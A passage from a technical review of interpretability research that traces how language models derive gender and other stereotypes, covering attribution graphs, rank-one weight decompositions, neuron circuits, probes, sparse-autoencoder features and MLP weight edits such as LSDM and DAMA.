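One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features that promote the names of capitals to make "Austin" more likely. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

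The graph also contained a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed "Texas". A model could likewise predict "he" after "doctor" through both a "male" feature and a direct link between the words.

Transcoders don't reproduce a model's activations exactly, so the graphs include uninterpretable error nodes that stand for whatever the features miss. Lindsey and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis to test on the original model. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes.

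*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that builds such graphs for open models of up to 14 billion parameters. It can trace the difference between two logits, such as those for "he" and "she".

Both projects hold the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run. In the library, freezing these weights and the normalisation factors makes each feature's input a linear function of earlier nodes, so the edge weights are exact, whereas ordinary gradients only approximate them. But the graph can show only what a head carried from "doctor" to "that", not why the head attended to "doctor". Poonia and Jain found that early MLP outputs at a persona word affected how strongly later heads attended to it. A graph with frozen attention has no edge for this influence.

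### Splitting weight matrices into rank-one parts

Bushnaq and colleagues decompose the model's weights instead of its activations, which allows them to treat attention and MLP layers in the same way. They trained a small transformer with four layers, numbered 0 to 3, and 67 million parameters. They then split the 24 weight matrices in its attention and MLP layers as follows:

1. They write each matrix $W$ approximately as a sum of very simple matrices, each of which is the product of two vectors:

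$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\mathsf T} \qquad\text{so that}\qquad Wx \approx \sum_c (v_c^{\mathsf T}x)\,u_c$$

Each part is a rank-one matrix. It measures how far the input $x$ extends along the direction $v_c$ and adds that multiple of $u_c$ to the output.

2. A second network estimates how important each part is at each token position, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. During training, they weaken or remove the parts that the second network rates as unimportant. A part rated 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1, while a part rated 1 keeps its full strength. If the model's output changes, training adjusts the parts and the ratings.
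4. A further penalty keeps the number of important parts low.

In step 3, they choose some of the strengths at random and others with an adversarial procedure, which searches for the combination that changes the output most.

The finished decomposition uses about 10,000 parts, and an average of 205 matter at any one token. It reproduces the model imperfectly. With unimportant parts set to random strengths, the average prediction loss rises from 2.71 to 2.84, which the original model reached after about 27% of its training.

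For a single prediction, the researchers rate the parts again and keep only those that matter for that word at that position. They also multiply each edge by the importance of its source.

### Two pathways to "her"

The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". The pruned graph for this prediction has 150 parts, and the two largest contributions to "her" come from separate pathways. The numbers in the table identify individual parts.

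| Stage | Gender pathway | Pronoun pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "princess" | "lost" |
| MLP, layer 0 | 327, then 3473 | Several parts that respond to verbs, including 3063 and 1189 |
| MLP, layer 2 | | 401, then 773 |
| Attention, layer 3 | 676 at "princess", then 281 at "lost" | |
| Output | Raises "her" | Raises "her" |

The largest contribution comes from part 281 in the layer 3 attention output matrix. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed this part from the full model, the top prediction changed to "his". Part 281 receives information from part 676 of the value matrix, which helps determine what attention copies from "princess". Part 676 depends most on part 3473 in the second matrix of the layer 0 MLP. That part depends most on part 327 in the first matrix, which gets its input directly from the embedding of "princess".

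Part 3473 is active on female names and other words associated with women, so it is the best candidate for the part that adds "female". It is also active in unrelated contexts, many of them scientific. This pathway matches the first two steps of Prakash and Lee's account, in which an early MLP layer adds gender at the noun and attention carries it forward.

It is less clear that the MLP layer derives the gender, because part 327 may respond to a direction in the embedding of "princess" that already represents "female". Testing how well this direction separates the embeddings of male and female words could help settle this.

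The copying mechanism isn't specific to gender. The key part that helps attention find "princess" is important on almost every token, and the researchers interpret it as part of a general mechanism for copying information from the previous token. It can copy from "princess" because that word comes directly before "lost". In "The doctor said that", "said" comes between "doctor" and "that", so a model would need a different head or an additional copying step.

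The pronoun pathway starts at the verb. Part 401 in layer 2 is important mainly on words that function as verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", for example, it is important on the first "like" but not the second. Part 401's output activates part 773, which tends to be important when the model is about to predict what Bushnaq and colleagues call an object pronoun.

"Her" can be an object, as in "lost her", or a possessive, as in "lost her crown". The same pathway appears in the graph for "The prince lost his crown", where the object form would be "him". So the pathway must support possessives too, and in both sentences it signals that a possessive pronoun is likely to follow.

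The order of the layers also matters for Prakash and Lee's third step, combination. On the gender pathway, "female" reaches "lost" in the attention of layer 3, after the layer 2 MLP has produced its output. The two strongest pathways therefore don't meet in an MLP layer. One promotes words that refer to women and the other promotes pronouns, so both promote "her". Adding their effects may be enough to explain the prediction, though some other parts of the graph could still combine gender with grammar.

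### How complete the graph is

Bushnaq and colleagues checked the graph by changing the strength of the parts outside it. They did the same with a much smaller graph of six parts, which they had pruned without random or adversarial masks. Those six are nearly the same as the strongest parts of the two pathways.

| Probability of "her" | 150 parts | Six parts |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.586 | 0.586 |
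| Only the parts in the graph | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Other parts at random strengths | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Other parts at adversarial strengths | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The 1.000 shows that the 150 parts are sufficient to produce "her", but they don't completely explain the model's prediction. The full model gives 41% of the probability to other words, and a complete graph would reproduce that too. The pruning procedure rewarded a high probability for "her", so it did not favor keeping parts that support the alternatives.

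Random masks are a weak test because the effects of many parts can cancel out. Suppose one part outside the graph adds 3 to the logit of "his" and another subtracts 3. Removing both has no effect, so neither seems to matter. Removing only the second raises the logit of "his" by 3, which may put it above "her". Randomly chosen strengths for thousands of parts are unlikely to produce many such harmful combinations, whereas an adversarial search looks for them.

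If the 150 parts were all that mattered, no setting of the others should have reduced the probability of "her" below its original value. The drop to 0.443 therefore means the graph leaves out relevant parts. The odds of "her" fall from about 1.4 to 1 in the full model to 0.8 to 1. That is a moderate loss, but the search took only four optimisation steps, and a longer one might have found a combination that lowered the odds further.

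It is less clear how much this matters for the model's normal behaviour. With enough steps, an adversarial search can exploit weak interactions between parts, even if those interactions hardly affect the model's output on ordinary text. Long searches also make the decomposition of the whole model diverge from the original output, with a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160. The researchers don't know how robust to such searches a good explanation needs to be.

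The graph's six parts predict "her" on their own, and they also work for "The lady lost her crown". But the graph omits the parts that suppress competing predictions, so an adversarial mask can eliminate "her" almost entirely. Someone who tested the graph only by removing everything else would probably conclude that the model needs just six parts to choose the pronoun.

The same problem could affect the circuits that Veloso and Schütze found for "nurse" and "sister", because replacing everything outside a circuit at once tests only one of many possible combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much circuit research has this weakness.

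The model's small size is a more basic limitation. LLaMA-3-8B has about 120 times as many parameters and eight times as many layers. In a four-layer network, only the layer 0 MLP is clearly early, and information can't move between positions after the attention in layer 3. The princess graph can't show whether a larger model would copy gender in its lower, middle or upper layers.

A first step towards studying stereotypes would be to run the same analysis on "The nurse lost her keys", provided the small model prefers "her" there. If part 3473 were also important at "nurse", and removing it weakened the preference for "her" after both nouns, the model would be using some of the same parts for stereotyped and factual gender.

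### "His" as the default

The prince prompt produced a similar graph, with 160 parts and a probability of 0.512 for "his". Of the 150 parts in the princess graph, 95 also appear in the prince graph at the same token position, but the parts that carry "female" do not. The parts in their place are active in both male and female contexts, but more often in male ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt using only the six strongest parts from the prince prompt, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model predicts male pronouns unless something in the text counts against them.

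An informal blog post, *Micro-experiment*, describes a similar asymmetry in Gemma-2-2B. It uses transcoder graphs for the prompts "John was a young" and "Mary was a young", which the model tends to complete with "man" and "woman". Among the features that contributed most, those related to gender supplied 73.8% of the activation for "woman" but only 28.8% for "man", not counting error nodes. Steering the female features with a factor of −0.1 changed "woman" to "man", but steering the male features with a factor of −1.0 didn't produce a female noun.

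These are only two prompts, and the author is unsure whether the percentages are the best measure. Most of the gender features were in the last four to six of the model's 26 layers, so they may help select the output word without deriving gender from the name.

Still, a male default would be a problem for Prakash and Lee's feature map, in which early MLP layers derive "male" from "doctor". The model might predict "he" because nothing in the sentence suggests a woman. Patching in activations from "nanny" would then change the pronoun to "she" by adding "female", even though there was no "male" feature to replace.

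Limisiewicz and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B leaned towards "he" even for neutral words, but more strongly for stereotypically male ones. A default could therefore explain some of the preference for "he" after "doctor", with a "male" feature adding to it. Comparing "doctor" with occupations that people rate as neutral and the model treats as neutral, using the same verbs, could separate the two. Only the preference for "he" beyond this baseline would need to be explained by a feature derived from "doctor".

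### Tracing through ordinary neurons

Transcoders and weight decompositions both require a lot of extra training. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that a model's own neurons, the hidden units of its MLP layers, can work just as well.

One test used subject–verb agreement, where the model has to choose, for example, "are" over "is" after "The parents". In Llama-3.1-8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the preference for the correct verb, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it. Circuits made of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates, which earlier comparisons had used. A better gradient method closed most of the remaining gap to sparse autoencoders. The method freezes attention weights and other nonlinear steps when it calculates gradients, but the circuits were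 evaluated in the original model.

Using neurons also avoids the need for error nodes, since neurons are part of the model itself. But they can be hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues rely partly on automatically generated descriptions, and acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to understand easily.

Their closest example to a stereotyped completion is in an appendix, where a user mentions going to the gym regularly and lifting heavy weights, then asks for a Wikipedia-style information box about themselves. The model fills in the gender as "Male", though the user never stated it. The case is promising for tracing how a model derives gender from a stereotype, although the information box format practically forces the model to name a gender.

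The researchers compared neurons across users the model labelled male, female or non-binary. The two neurons that contributed most distinctively to "Male" are in layers 24 and 27 of 32, and their descriptions mention gender markers. These neurons probably help the model write the answer. None of the descriptions listed for male users mentions exercise.

Averaging over many users may explain that. A neuron that links weightlifting with men would matter for this user but not for most others, so it wouldn't stand out in the comparison. Finding it would require a graph for this one message and a counterfactual that changes only the hobby. Researchers could then suppress the neurons that respond to the hobby and check whether "Male" becomes less likely. Arora and colleagues leave the circuit for future work and note that the model doesn't store its inferences about users at a fixed token position.

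## Where stereotype information can be read and where it affects the output

Studies of trained models often find stereotypes in the middle or last layers, well above the early MLP layers in Prakash and Lee's account. The most detailed of these studies, *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin et al., 2026), examined Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Probes worked best around the middle of each network, while attribution patching scores were highest in the final layer. Neither result is good evidence against an early origin, because both measures would peak after the early layers even if early MLP layers derived the association.

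### Probing finished answers

The test items come from MBBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. In one item, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on a phone, and the question is who was not comfortable using it. Without further information, the correct answer is that it's impossible to tell. Adding a sentence about the grandson struggling with the app makes him the correct answer. Llama-3.1-8B chose the grandfather in three of the four languages without that sentence, and still chose him in Dutch with it.

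For the probe, Tumurchuluun and colleagues used items that contain such a sentence and appended either the correct answer or the stereotyped one. They averaged the residual stream over every token, including the answer, and trained a logistic regression at each layer to tell the two versions apart. They measured macro-F1, which weights both classes equally and is about 0.5 at chance. In Llama, it began to rise around layer 8 and peaked at 0.845 in layer 15 of 32. In Qwen, which has 36 layers, and Gemma, which has 42, it peaked at about 0.9 in layers 21 to 23. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance.

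The probe can't identify the stereotyped answer just from the fact that a grandfather is old, because items in this format also come with a reversed question, such as who was comfortable with the phone, for which "grandson" is the stereotyped answer. The model must therefore compare the answer with the question and the story, which it can do only after attention has combined information from all three. The results for OLMo-7B, a mainly English model, fit this explanation. Its probes reached 0.757 in English but averaged only 0.556 in the other three languages, where the model presumably processes the stories less well.

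The probe may be detecting contradictions with the story rather than stereotypes. The stereotyped answer is also the wrong one in every pair, so detecting either would give the same score. Researchers could test this with stories in which the grandfather is the one struggling. If the probe still separated "grandfather" from "grandson" in the same way, it would be responding to the stereotype.

How early a probe can read stereotype information depends heavily on the distinction it has to make. With a different task, a probe can succeed before the first layer. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) used pairs such as "The Hispanic is usually dirty" and "The Hispanic is usually clean". A classifier had to identify the stereotyped sentence in each pair. It was right 73% of the time using only GPT-2 Small's token embeddings, and a probe on the attention outputs of all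 twelve layers did no better. Words like "dirty" probably occur more often in the stereotyped sentences, so the classifier may need little more than the word itself.

### Attribution to the whole residual stream

For their second measure, Tumurchuluun and colleagues applied attribution patching to the residual stream after each layer. In one comparison, the clean prompt included the sentence that settles the question and the corrupted prompt left it out. They measured the margin $m$, the logit of the correct option minus that of its strongest competitor, and scored each layer as

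$$\text{Attr}(\ell) \approx \nabla_{a_\ell^{\text{corr}}} m \cdot \big(a_\ell^{\text{clean}} - a_\ell^{\text{corr}}\big)$$

where $a_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. In Llama, the average size of the score was 0.394 at the final layer, compared with 0.237 across all layers. All three models peaked at the final layer. The distance from the probe's peak was 53% of the network's depth in Llama, 48% in Gemma and 36% in Qwen.

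A peak at the final layer is close to guaranteed, because the model computes its prediction from the residual stream at the last position after that layer. Replacing that vector with the one from the clean run gives the clean run's prediction, wherever the model derived the relevant information. In lower layers, only some of that information has reached the last position, so the same replacement usually has a smaller effect.

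The alternative is to replace the residual stream at every position. In that case, real patching would have the same effect at every layer, because the layers above would just repeat the clean run. The linear estimates would also be equal if the network were linear. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the runs after one layer, $J$ the matrix by which the next layer multiplies that difference, and $g$ the gradient of $m$ after that next layer. Then

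$$(J^{\mathsf T}g)\cdot\delta = g\cdot(J\delta)$$

The left side is the first layer's score and the right side is the next layer's. If the scores cover all positions, they can rise towards the output only because real networks aren't linear, which makes the estimate's error differ between layers. Nanda considers attribution patching unreliable for the residual stream for much the same reason. The paper doesn't specify which positions the scores cover or how it aligns a prompt with a shorter version of itself.

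The gap of 36% to 53% mainly reflects how far the probe's peak is from the end of the network. It doesn't measure how long a stereotype stays in the model before affecting the output. Tumurchuluun and colleagues are still right that finding where information can be read and finding where it affects the output are separate tasks.

### What the three-step account predicts

If early MLP layers derive "male" from "doctor", attention copies it to "that", and later layers turn it into "he", then different measurements on "The doctor said that" should peak in very different places. In the table, the second prompt is "The nurse said that". The last row applies to questions like those in MBBQ.

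| Measurement | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the occupation's stereotyped gender at "doctor" | High | High | High or lower |
| Same probe at "that" | Chance | Rising | High |
| Swap MLP outputs at "doctor" | Large effect | Small effect | No effect |
| Swap residual stream at "doctor" | Large effect | Falling effect | No effect |
| Swap residual stream at "that" | Little effect | Rising effect | Full effect |
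| Probe for whether an answer contradicts a story | Chance | Rising | High or lower |

Tumurchuluun and colleagues' probe corresponds to the last row, and their attribution scores correspond to the row above it if they cover only the last position. Their results are consistent with Prakash and Lee's account, but they would look the same if attention carried "doctor" to the end of the sentence and late layers worked out "he" from that. Measurements at the occupation word are a better test. If swapping early MLP outputs there had little effect on the pronoun, that would count against the account.

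### Features across languages and categories

Tumurchuluun and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for individual features. For each layer and social category, they kept the three features that best distinguished the stereotyped answer from the alternative, such as "grandfather" from "grandson". They kept 1,741 features from Llama-Scope, a collection of autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B. Of these, 139 had published descriptions, and 123 of those matched the category. The matches included features for pronouns, family roles and old age.

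All 139 features were in layers 11 to 31. The method also kept features from lower layers, but over 90% of the total had no description, so early layers may contain such features without labels.

The researchers then removed features one at a time and measured the change in bias on SHADES, a separate stereotype benchmark. They called a feature language-agnostic if the standard deviation of its effects in English, Spanish and Dutch was less than half their average size. For example, hypothetical effects of −0.10, −0.08 and −0.06 have a standard deviation about 0.2 times their average size, so the feature would qualify. If the last effect were +0.06, the ratio would be about 0.9 and the feature would not qualify.

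Between 6% and 18% of the features passed, depending on the collection of autoencoders. None passed the same test across social categories, which is unsurprising because a feature for "male" has no obvious reason to affect stereotypes about poverty or disability. Derivation in early layers could also explain why few features worked across languages, since those layers have to process different words and word fragments in each language. Measurement noise would also lower both figures, because it increases the variation between test sets even if a feature's true effect is constant.

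The average effect of removing a feature depended strongly on the autoencoder:

| Autoencoders | Features active at once | Average change in bias |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | 50 | −0.055 |
| Gemma-Scope | about 158 | −0.016 |
| Llama, multilingual | about 10,827 | +0.0002 |
| Qwen, multilingual | about 26,893 | −0.0008 |

The last two are hardly sparse. Each has 32,768 features, so about a third are active at once in one and over 80% in the other. With so many active, removing a single feature should change little.

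Reconstruction error could also contribute to this pattern. According to the formula in the paper, the intervention replaces the model's activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, minus one feature. If the baseline is the unmodified model, each measured change includes the effect of reconstruction error, which tends to be larger when fewer features are active. Using the full reconstruction as the baseline would remove this error from the comparison.

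In Llama-Scope, features in lower layers had slightly larger effects, with correlations between depth and effect size of −0.19 for language-agnostic features and −0.12 for the others. The attribution scores show the opposite trend. These correlations are too weak to support an early origin, especially since errors introduced in a low layer pass through more of the network. Still, the study's interventions provide no evidence that the final layers matter most.

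### Female associations behind a male answer

A model can also compute a feature that doesn't determine its answer. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, studied four models that accept both images and text. Such models convert an image into a sequence of vectors, roughly one per patch, which pass through the same layers as text tokens.

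For 15 occupations, the researchers generated images of people whose gender wasn't visible, such as faceless figures. When they asked the models to guess "male" or "female" in one word, the models mostly answered "male", even for occupations where most workers are women. The share of male answers was 88% to 97% for hairdressers and 72% to 97% for babysitters, depending on the model.

To measure gender associations, Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared each patch's vector with a balanced list of male and female words. They took the 20 most similar words and subtracted the share of male words from the share of female words, so 14 female and 6 male words would give a score of 0.4. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the patches with the strongest associations leaned female in the middle layers, but much less so near the end of the network. For firefighters and construction workers,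 the male leaning persisted to the final layer. The researchers conclude that late layers filter out female associations.

The drop at the end can't by itself explain the male answers. A model produces its answer at the last text position, and attention in the final layer reads the previous layer's output at the image patches. No later layer reads the final layer's output at those patches. Attention may already have carried the female association to the text before it fades.

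A default preference for "male" could explain the answers without any filtering. Suppose the picture of a florist raises "female" by 1.0 relative to "male", but the model already prefers "male" by 1.5. It will answer "male" even though the female association reached the output in full.

An intervention in Qwen2-VL-7B shows that the mid-layer association affects the answer. Marin-Llobet and colleagues removed a gender direction from all image patches at layer 16, where the female leaning was strongest. The share of female answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, with 20 images for each occupation. Adding a female direction at the same layer changed a male answer to a female one, while a random vector of the same size did not. In many images, however, the association isn't strong enough to decide the answer.

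Likewise, a text model that preferred "he" after "The florist said that" might still have derived "female" from "florist". But the late fading seems to be specific to images. When the researchers entered only occupation names, the female associations of "nurse", "florist" and "librarian" grew stronger towards the output.

### Neurons that a probe needs and the model doesn't

Other researchers have tried to locate stereotypes in individual neurons or connections. Their results differ partly because they looked for different things. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (*Localized, unstable, and entangled*, 2026) traced models' tendency to continue sentences about "us" more positively than sentences about "them". Gamboa, Feng and Lee (*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, 2026) looked for neurons that favour one social group over another when the model fills in a blank.

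| Study | Part of the model | Prompts | Measure | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D'Souza | Single coordinates of embeddings, attention outputs and MLP outputs | Sentences with a stereotyped word or its opposite | Likelihood of the stereotyped word | Spread over all layers, with tiny effects |
| Prama and colleagues | Connections between components | 660 prompts about groups, framed as "we" or "they" | Probability of positive minus negative next words | Middle and late layers |
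| Gamboa and colleagues | Hidden units of MLP layers | Stereotyped statements with the group left blank | Gap between the probabilities of two groups | Mostly the last two layers in Llama |

In his first experiment, D'Souza looked for coordinates in GPT-2 Small that were much more active on a stereotyped word than on its opposite or on an unrelated word. He scored each one by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_{\text{stereotype}}}{a_{\text{opposite}}} + \frac{a_{\text{stereotype}}}{a_{\text{unrelated}}}\right)$$

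Some scores were very large, with a maximum of 707,766. A ratio this large doesn't require a strong response to stereotypes, because dividing an ordinary activation of 0.7 by one of 0.000001 gives 700,000. The method may mostly have found coordinates that happened to be almost zero on another word.

He then set 300 of the highest-scoring coordinates to zero, one at a time. On average, this changed the likelihood of the stereotyped word by 0.01% to 0.03%. The largest effect in the results table is 0.71%, although the text gives a maximum of 2.38%.

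The result is weak evidence about whether important neurons exist. D'Souza chose the coordinates by their activation at words like "dirty", but a model predicts "dirty" from the positions before it. A coordinate that responds to the word after it appears may not have helped predict it. Even a neuron that did help might have a small effect on its own if others carry the same information.

His second experiment better illustrates the difference between information a probe can read and information the model uses. He ranked the neurons in the attention outputs by how much they helped his probe recognise stereotyped sentences. Removing about 5% of them from the probe's input reduced its accuracy to chance. But when he switched off the highest-ranked neurons in the models, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the stereotyped sentence fell only from 56.0% to 55.9% in GPT-2 Small and from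 58.2% to 57.7% in Llama-3.2-1B.

### Bias neurons in the last two layers

Gamboa and colleagues selected neurons by their estimated contribution to the gap between the probabilities of two answers, such as "women" and "men" for the blank in "___ are always too sensitive about things". They estimated this contribution with nearly the same gradient method that Veloso and Schütze used for pronouns. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most of the 500 highest-scoring neurons were in the last two of the 32 layers.

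Neurons in those layers write almost directly to the scores of "women" and "men", so they would score highly even if an early MLP layer had already derived "female" from "sensitive". The method uses one activation per neuron and prompt, and the paper doesn't specify which token it comes from. If the researchers measured it only at the last token, neurons that derive "female" at "sensitive" couldn't appear on the list. Neurons for disability stereotypes were an exception, with clusters in layers 1–2, 7–8 and 11. Gamboa and colleagues suggest that Llama may process these stereotypes differently.

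Switching off the 500 neurons lowered bias on a separate question-answering test by 85% in Llama, 26% in Olmo-3-7B and 22% in Gemma-3-4B. The test asks about two people without giving enough information to choose between them, so the correct answer is "unknown". Its bias score is

$$s = (1 - \text{accuracy})\left(2\,\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{not unknown}}} - 1\right)$$

A model that chooses between the two people at random gets a bias score of zero, as does a model that always answers correctly, so general damage can look like a reduction in bias. Llama had the largest reduction and also lost the most accuracy on knowledge tests, from 53% to 43%. The score also covers only the 150 stereotypes on which each intact model was most biased, so almost any disruption would tend to lower it.

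Changing neurons that the researchers chose with another method reduced Llama's bias by only 20%, so damage to the model alone is a less likely explanation for the larger reduction. Comparing against 500 random neurons from the same layers would be fairer, since neurons near the output can disrupt answers in ways that others can't.

The study also seems to contradict Tumurchuluun and colleagues, who found some features that worked across languages but none with similar effects across categories. In the study, the neurons for two social categories overlapped by 11% to 81%, while those for two languages overlapped by 7% to 31%. The prompts may explain part of this difference. Within one language, filling a blank with a single word involves much the same processing whether the word refers to age or religion, and neurons near the output may contribute to that processing, whereas in another language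 the model has to produce different words.

### Circuits that change with the prompts and the training

Prama and colleagues searched GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B for the connections that make continuations about "us" more positive. They took their measures and circuit test from *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, which used prompts about gender and demographic groups. That study found that the important connections shifted after further training.

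The new study scored each connection by how much it affected the probability of positive words minus that of negative words among the most likely next words. Few of the 300 highest-scoring connections involved early layers. These connections were most common around layers 8 and 9 of 12 in GPT-2 Small and around layer 20 of 32 in Llama-2. In Llama-3 they covered layers 14 to 23, with another cluster in layers 28 to 31. Because the score measures the tone of the next word, connections that help produce emotional words would score highly regardless of where the model first processed the group's name.

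The important connections also changed with the prompt. In GPT-2 Small, 76% of the most important connections for positive continuations about "us" were also among the most important for negative continuations about "them". The share fell to 69% in GPT-2 Large, 51% in Llama-2 and 33% in Llama-3. Two random sets of 300 connections would have less than 1% in common, so 33% is still a substantial overlap. But in Llama-3, a map based on one kind of sentence would miss most of the top connections for the other.

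After training on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the prompts, GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its top connections for "us", but Llama-2 kept only 2%. The large change in Llama-2 may reflect an unstable ranking as much as a change in the model. Llama-2 has about 542,000 possible connections, and small changes in thousands of similar scores could replace many of the top 300. Ranking the connections separately on two halves of the prompts, without training the model, would show how much the list changes by chance.

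Another result suggests that the circuits are incomplete. When the researchers kept only the 30 highest-ranked connections, the model's score in their main test differed from the intact model's by 61% to 86%. Most of the bias was missing, although the researchers describe this as recovering a substantial portion of it.

Patching the top 1% of connections lowered the bias score by 3% in GPT-2 Small and 36% in Llama-3, compared with 2% and 10% for random connections. These interventions also made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text. The top connections therefore matter more than random ones, but the experiment doesn't isolate a mechanism for bias.

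The study's layer counts also combine the two ends of each connection. A link from an early MLP layer to a late attention head adds one to each layer's count, but the counts don't show which token supplied the information. Sorting the connections by token position would be more useful for finding where the information originates, because it could show whether connections that start at the group's name come from lower layers than those that end at the predicted word.

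## Changing the weights of early MLP layers

If early MLP layers derive "male" from "doctor", changing their weights should weaken the preference for "he" after "The doctor said that". Several groups have made such changes to reduce bias, which also tests where the preference comes from. Editing early layers worked well in GPT-J and the first LLaMA models, but editing late layers also worked in some cases. However, when Prakash and Lee trained the early MLP layers of LLaMA-3-8B, the model's choice of pronouns hardly changed.

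### An MLP matrix as a key-value memory

Most of these edits change only the second matrix of an MLP layer, $W_F$, here written $W$. Researchers often describe this matrix as a memory. The activations of the layer's hidden units form a key $k$, and multiplying the key by the matrix gives a value $v$, the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream:

$$v \approx Wk$$

If the keys all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, one can build a matrix that returns every value exactly:

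$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\mathsf T}$$

Multiplying this matrix by $k_1$ gives $v_1$, because $k_1^{\mathsf T}k_1$ is 1 and the dot product of $k_1$ with every other key is 0. An editor could then replace the value for "nurse" without affecting "pilot". But real keys overlap, and if the dot product of these two were 0.3, the output for "pilot" would change by 0.3 times the change to the value for "nurse".

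Any matrix can be read as a memory in this way, so the description doesn't show that the model stores "female" as a separate entry under "nurse". It only gives a way to change what the layer adds at the word "nurse".

### LSDM in early, middle and top layers

Cai and colleagues call their editing method LSDM (Least Square Debias Method). They adapted it from a technique by Meng and colleagues for changing many facts at once, and applied it to layers 3 to 8:

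1. They generated 20 sentences for each of 299 occupations and recorded the key at the occupation's last token. These keys are the columns of a matrix $E$.
2. For each sentence, they searched for an MLP output that would make "he" and "she" equally likely without changing their combined probability or the probability of any other word. These target values form the matrix $V^*$.
3. They used Wikipedia text to estimate the keys of other words, $P$, whose values should stay the same.

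With $W_0$ as the original matrix, the new matrix $W$ minimises

$$\lVert WE - V^* \rVert^2 + \lVert WP - W_0P \rVert^2$$

The first term is small if occupations get their new values, and the second is small if other words keep their old ones. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$(WE - V^*)E^{\mathsf T} + (WP - W_0P)P^{\mathsf T} = 0$$

Writing $W = W_0 + \Delta$ turns the second bracket into $\Delta P$. Moving everything without $\Delta$ to the right gives

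$$\Delta\,(EE^{\mathsf T} + PP^{\mathsf T}) = (V^* - W_0E)E^{\mathsf T}$$

$$\Delta = (V^* - W_0E)\,E^{\mathsf T}\,(EE^{\mathsf T} + PP^{\mathsf T})^{-1}$$

An example with a single hidden unit shows the compromise. Suppose the unit has an activation of 1 on "nurse", its squared activations on other text add up to 3, and the output for "nurse" should fall by 2. Then $\Delta = -2 \cdot 1/(1+3) = -0.5$, so the output for "nurse" falls by only 0.5, a quarter of the desired change. The larger a unit's activations on other text, the less the edit changes its weights.

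To spread the edit over six layers, Cai and colleagues searched for the target values at layer 8. They then added a sixth of the required change in layer 3, a fifth in layer 4, and so on.

They also tried the method in the middle and near the top of three models. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the probabilities of "he" and "she" on Vig and colleagues' profession prompts.

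| Model | Unedited | Layers 3–8 | Middle layers | Top layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 23.4 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 23.1 |
| Llama-7B | 24.0 | 5.7 | 12.3 | 18.0 |
| Llama-13B | 25.5 | 9.8 | 10.6 | 13.5 |

Editing layers 3 to 8 reduced the gap most in every model, which Cai and colleagues present as proof of their tracing result. In Llama-13B, however, editing layers 17 to 22 reduced it almost as much. In Llama-7B, some of the reduction from editing layers 3 to 8 came from making both pronouns less likely. Their combined probability fell from 32.2% to 23.4%, which would have reduced the gap to about 17.5 points even if the ratio between them had stayed the same.

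The comparison also favours early layers for a reason unrelated to where the model derives the stereotype. The method targets the occupation word, and an edit there can affect the pronoun only if attention heads in higher layers still read from that word. By layer 21 of GPT-J's 28, attention heads have probably already moved most of the relevant information to later words. The top edit would then fail even if late MLP layers at the end of the sentence supplied the whole stereotype. The middle edits succeeded, which suggests that attention heads still read from the occupation word fairly late. Ahsan and colleagues' patches in layer 18 of OLMo suggest the same.

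Another limitation is that the search for target values accepts any MLP output that balances the two pronouns. It could find one that removes only "female" from "nurse", or one that makes "nurse" look like "person". Both would narrow the gap, but only the first would support the idea of a separate gender feature.

On seven general tests of reasoning and comprehension, the edited models scored about as well as the originals. GPT-J's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 69.1% to 68.6%, while fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 42.9%. But these tests don't measure what the model still associates with nurses, or which pronoun it chooses for "sister". For the middle edit of GPT-J, the published scores on all seven tests match the unedited model's to two decimal places. An edit that nearly halved the gender gap should have changed at least one score slightly,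 so the row may be a copying error.

Cai and colleagues left ten gender-neutral occupations out of the edit, but it still reduced the gap for them by about a third. The edit may therefore have weakened something many occupations share, which could be a gender feature or a general tendency to predict "he".

### Projecting gender out of late layers

Limisiewicz and colleagues found effects in both early and late MLP layers of LLaMA-7B, but they edited only late ones, layers 21 to 29 of 32. Their method, DAMA (Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation), removes certain directions from every output of the MLP layers it edits.

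For prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because", they searched for three MLP outputs at the last token, one that would make the model predict "he", one for "she" and one for "they". They then used partial least squares, a statistical method that finds directions in one set of vectors related to another set, to identify 256 of the 4,096 dimensions of the layer's output as most related to these pronoun values. With those directions as the columns of a matrix $B$, the new weights are

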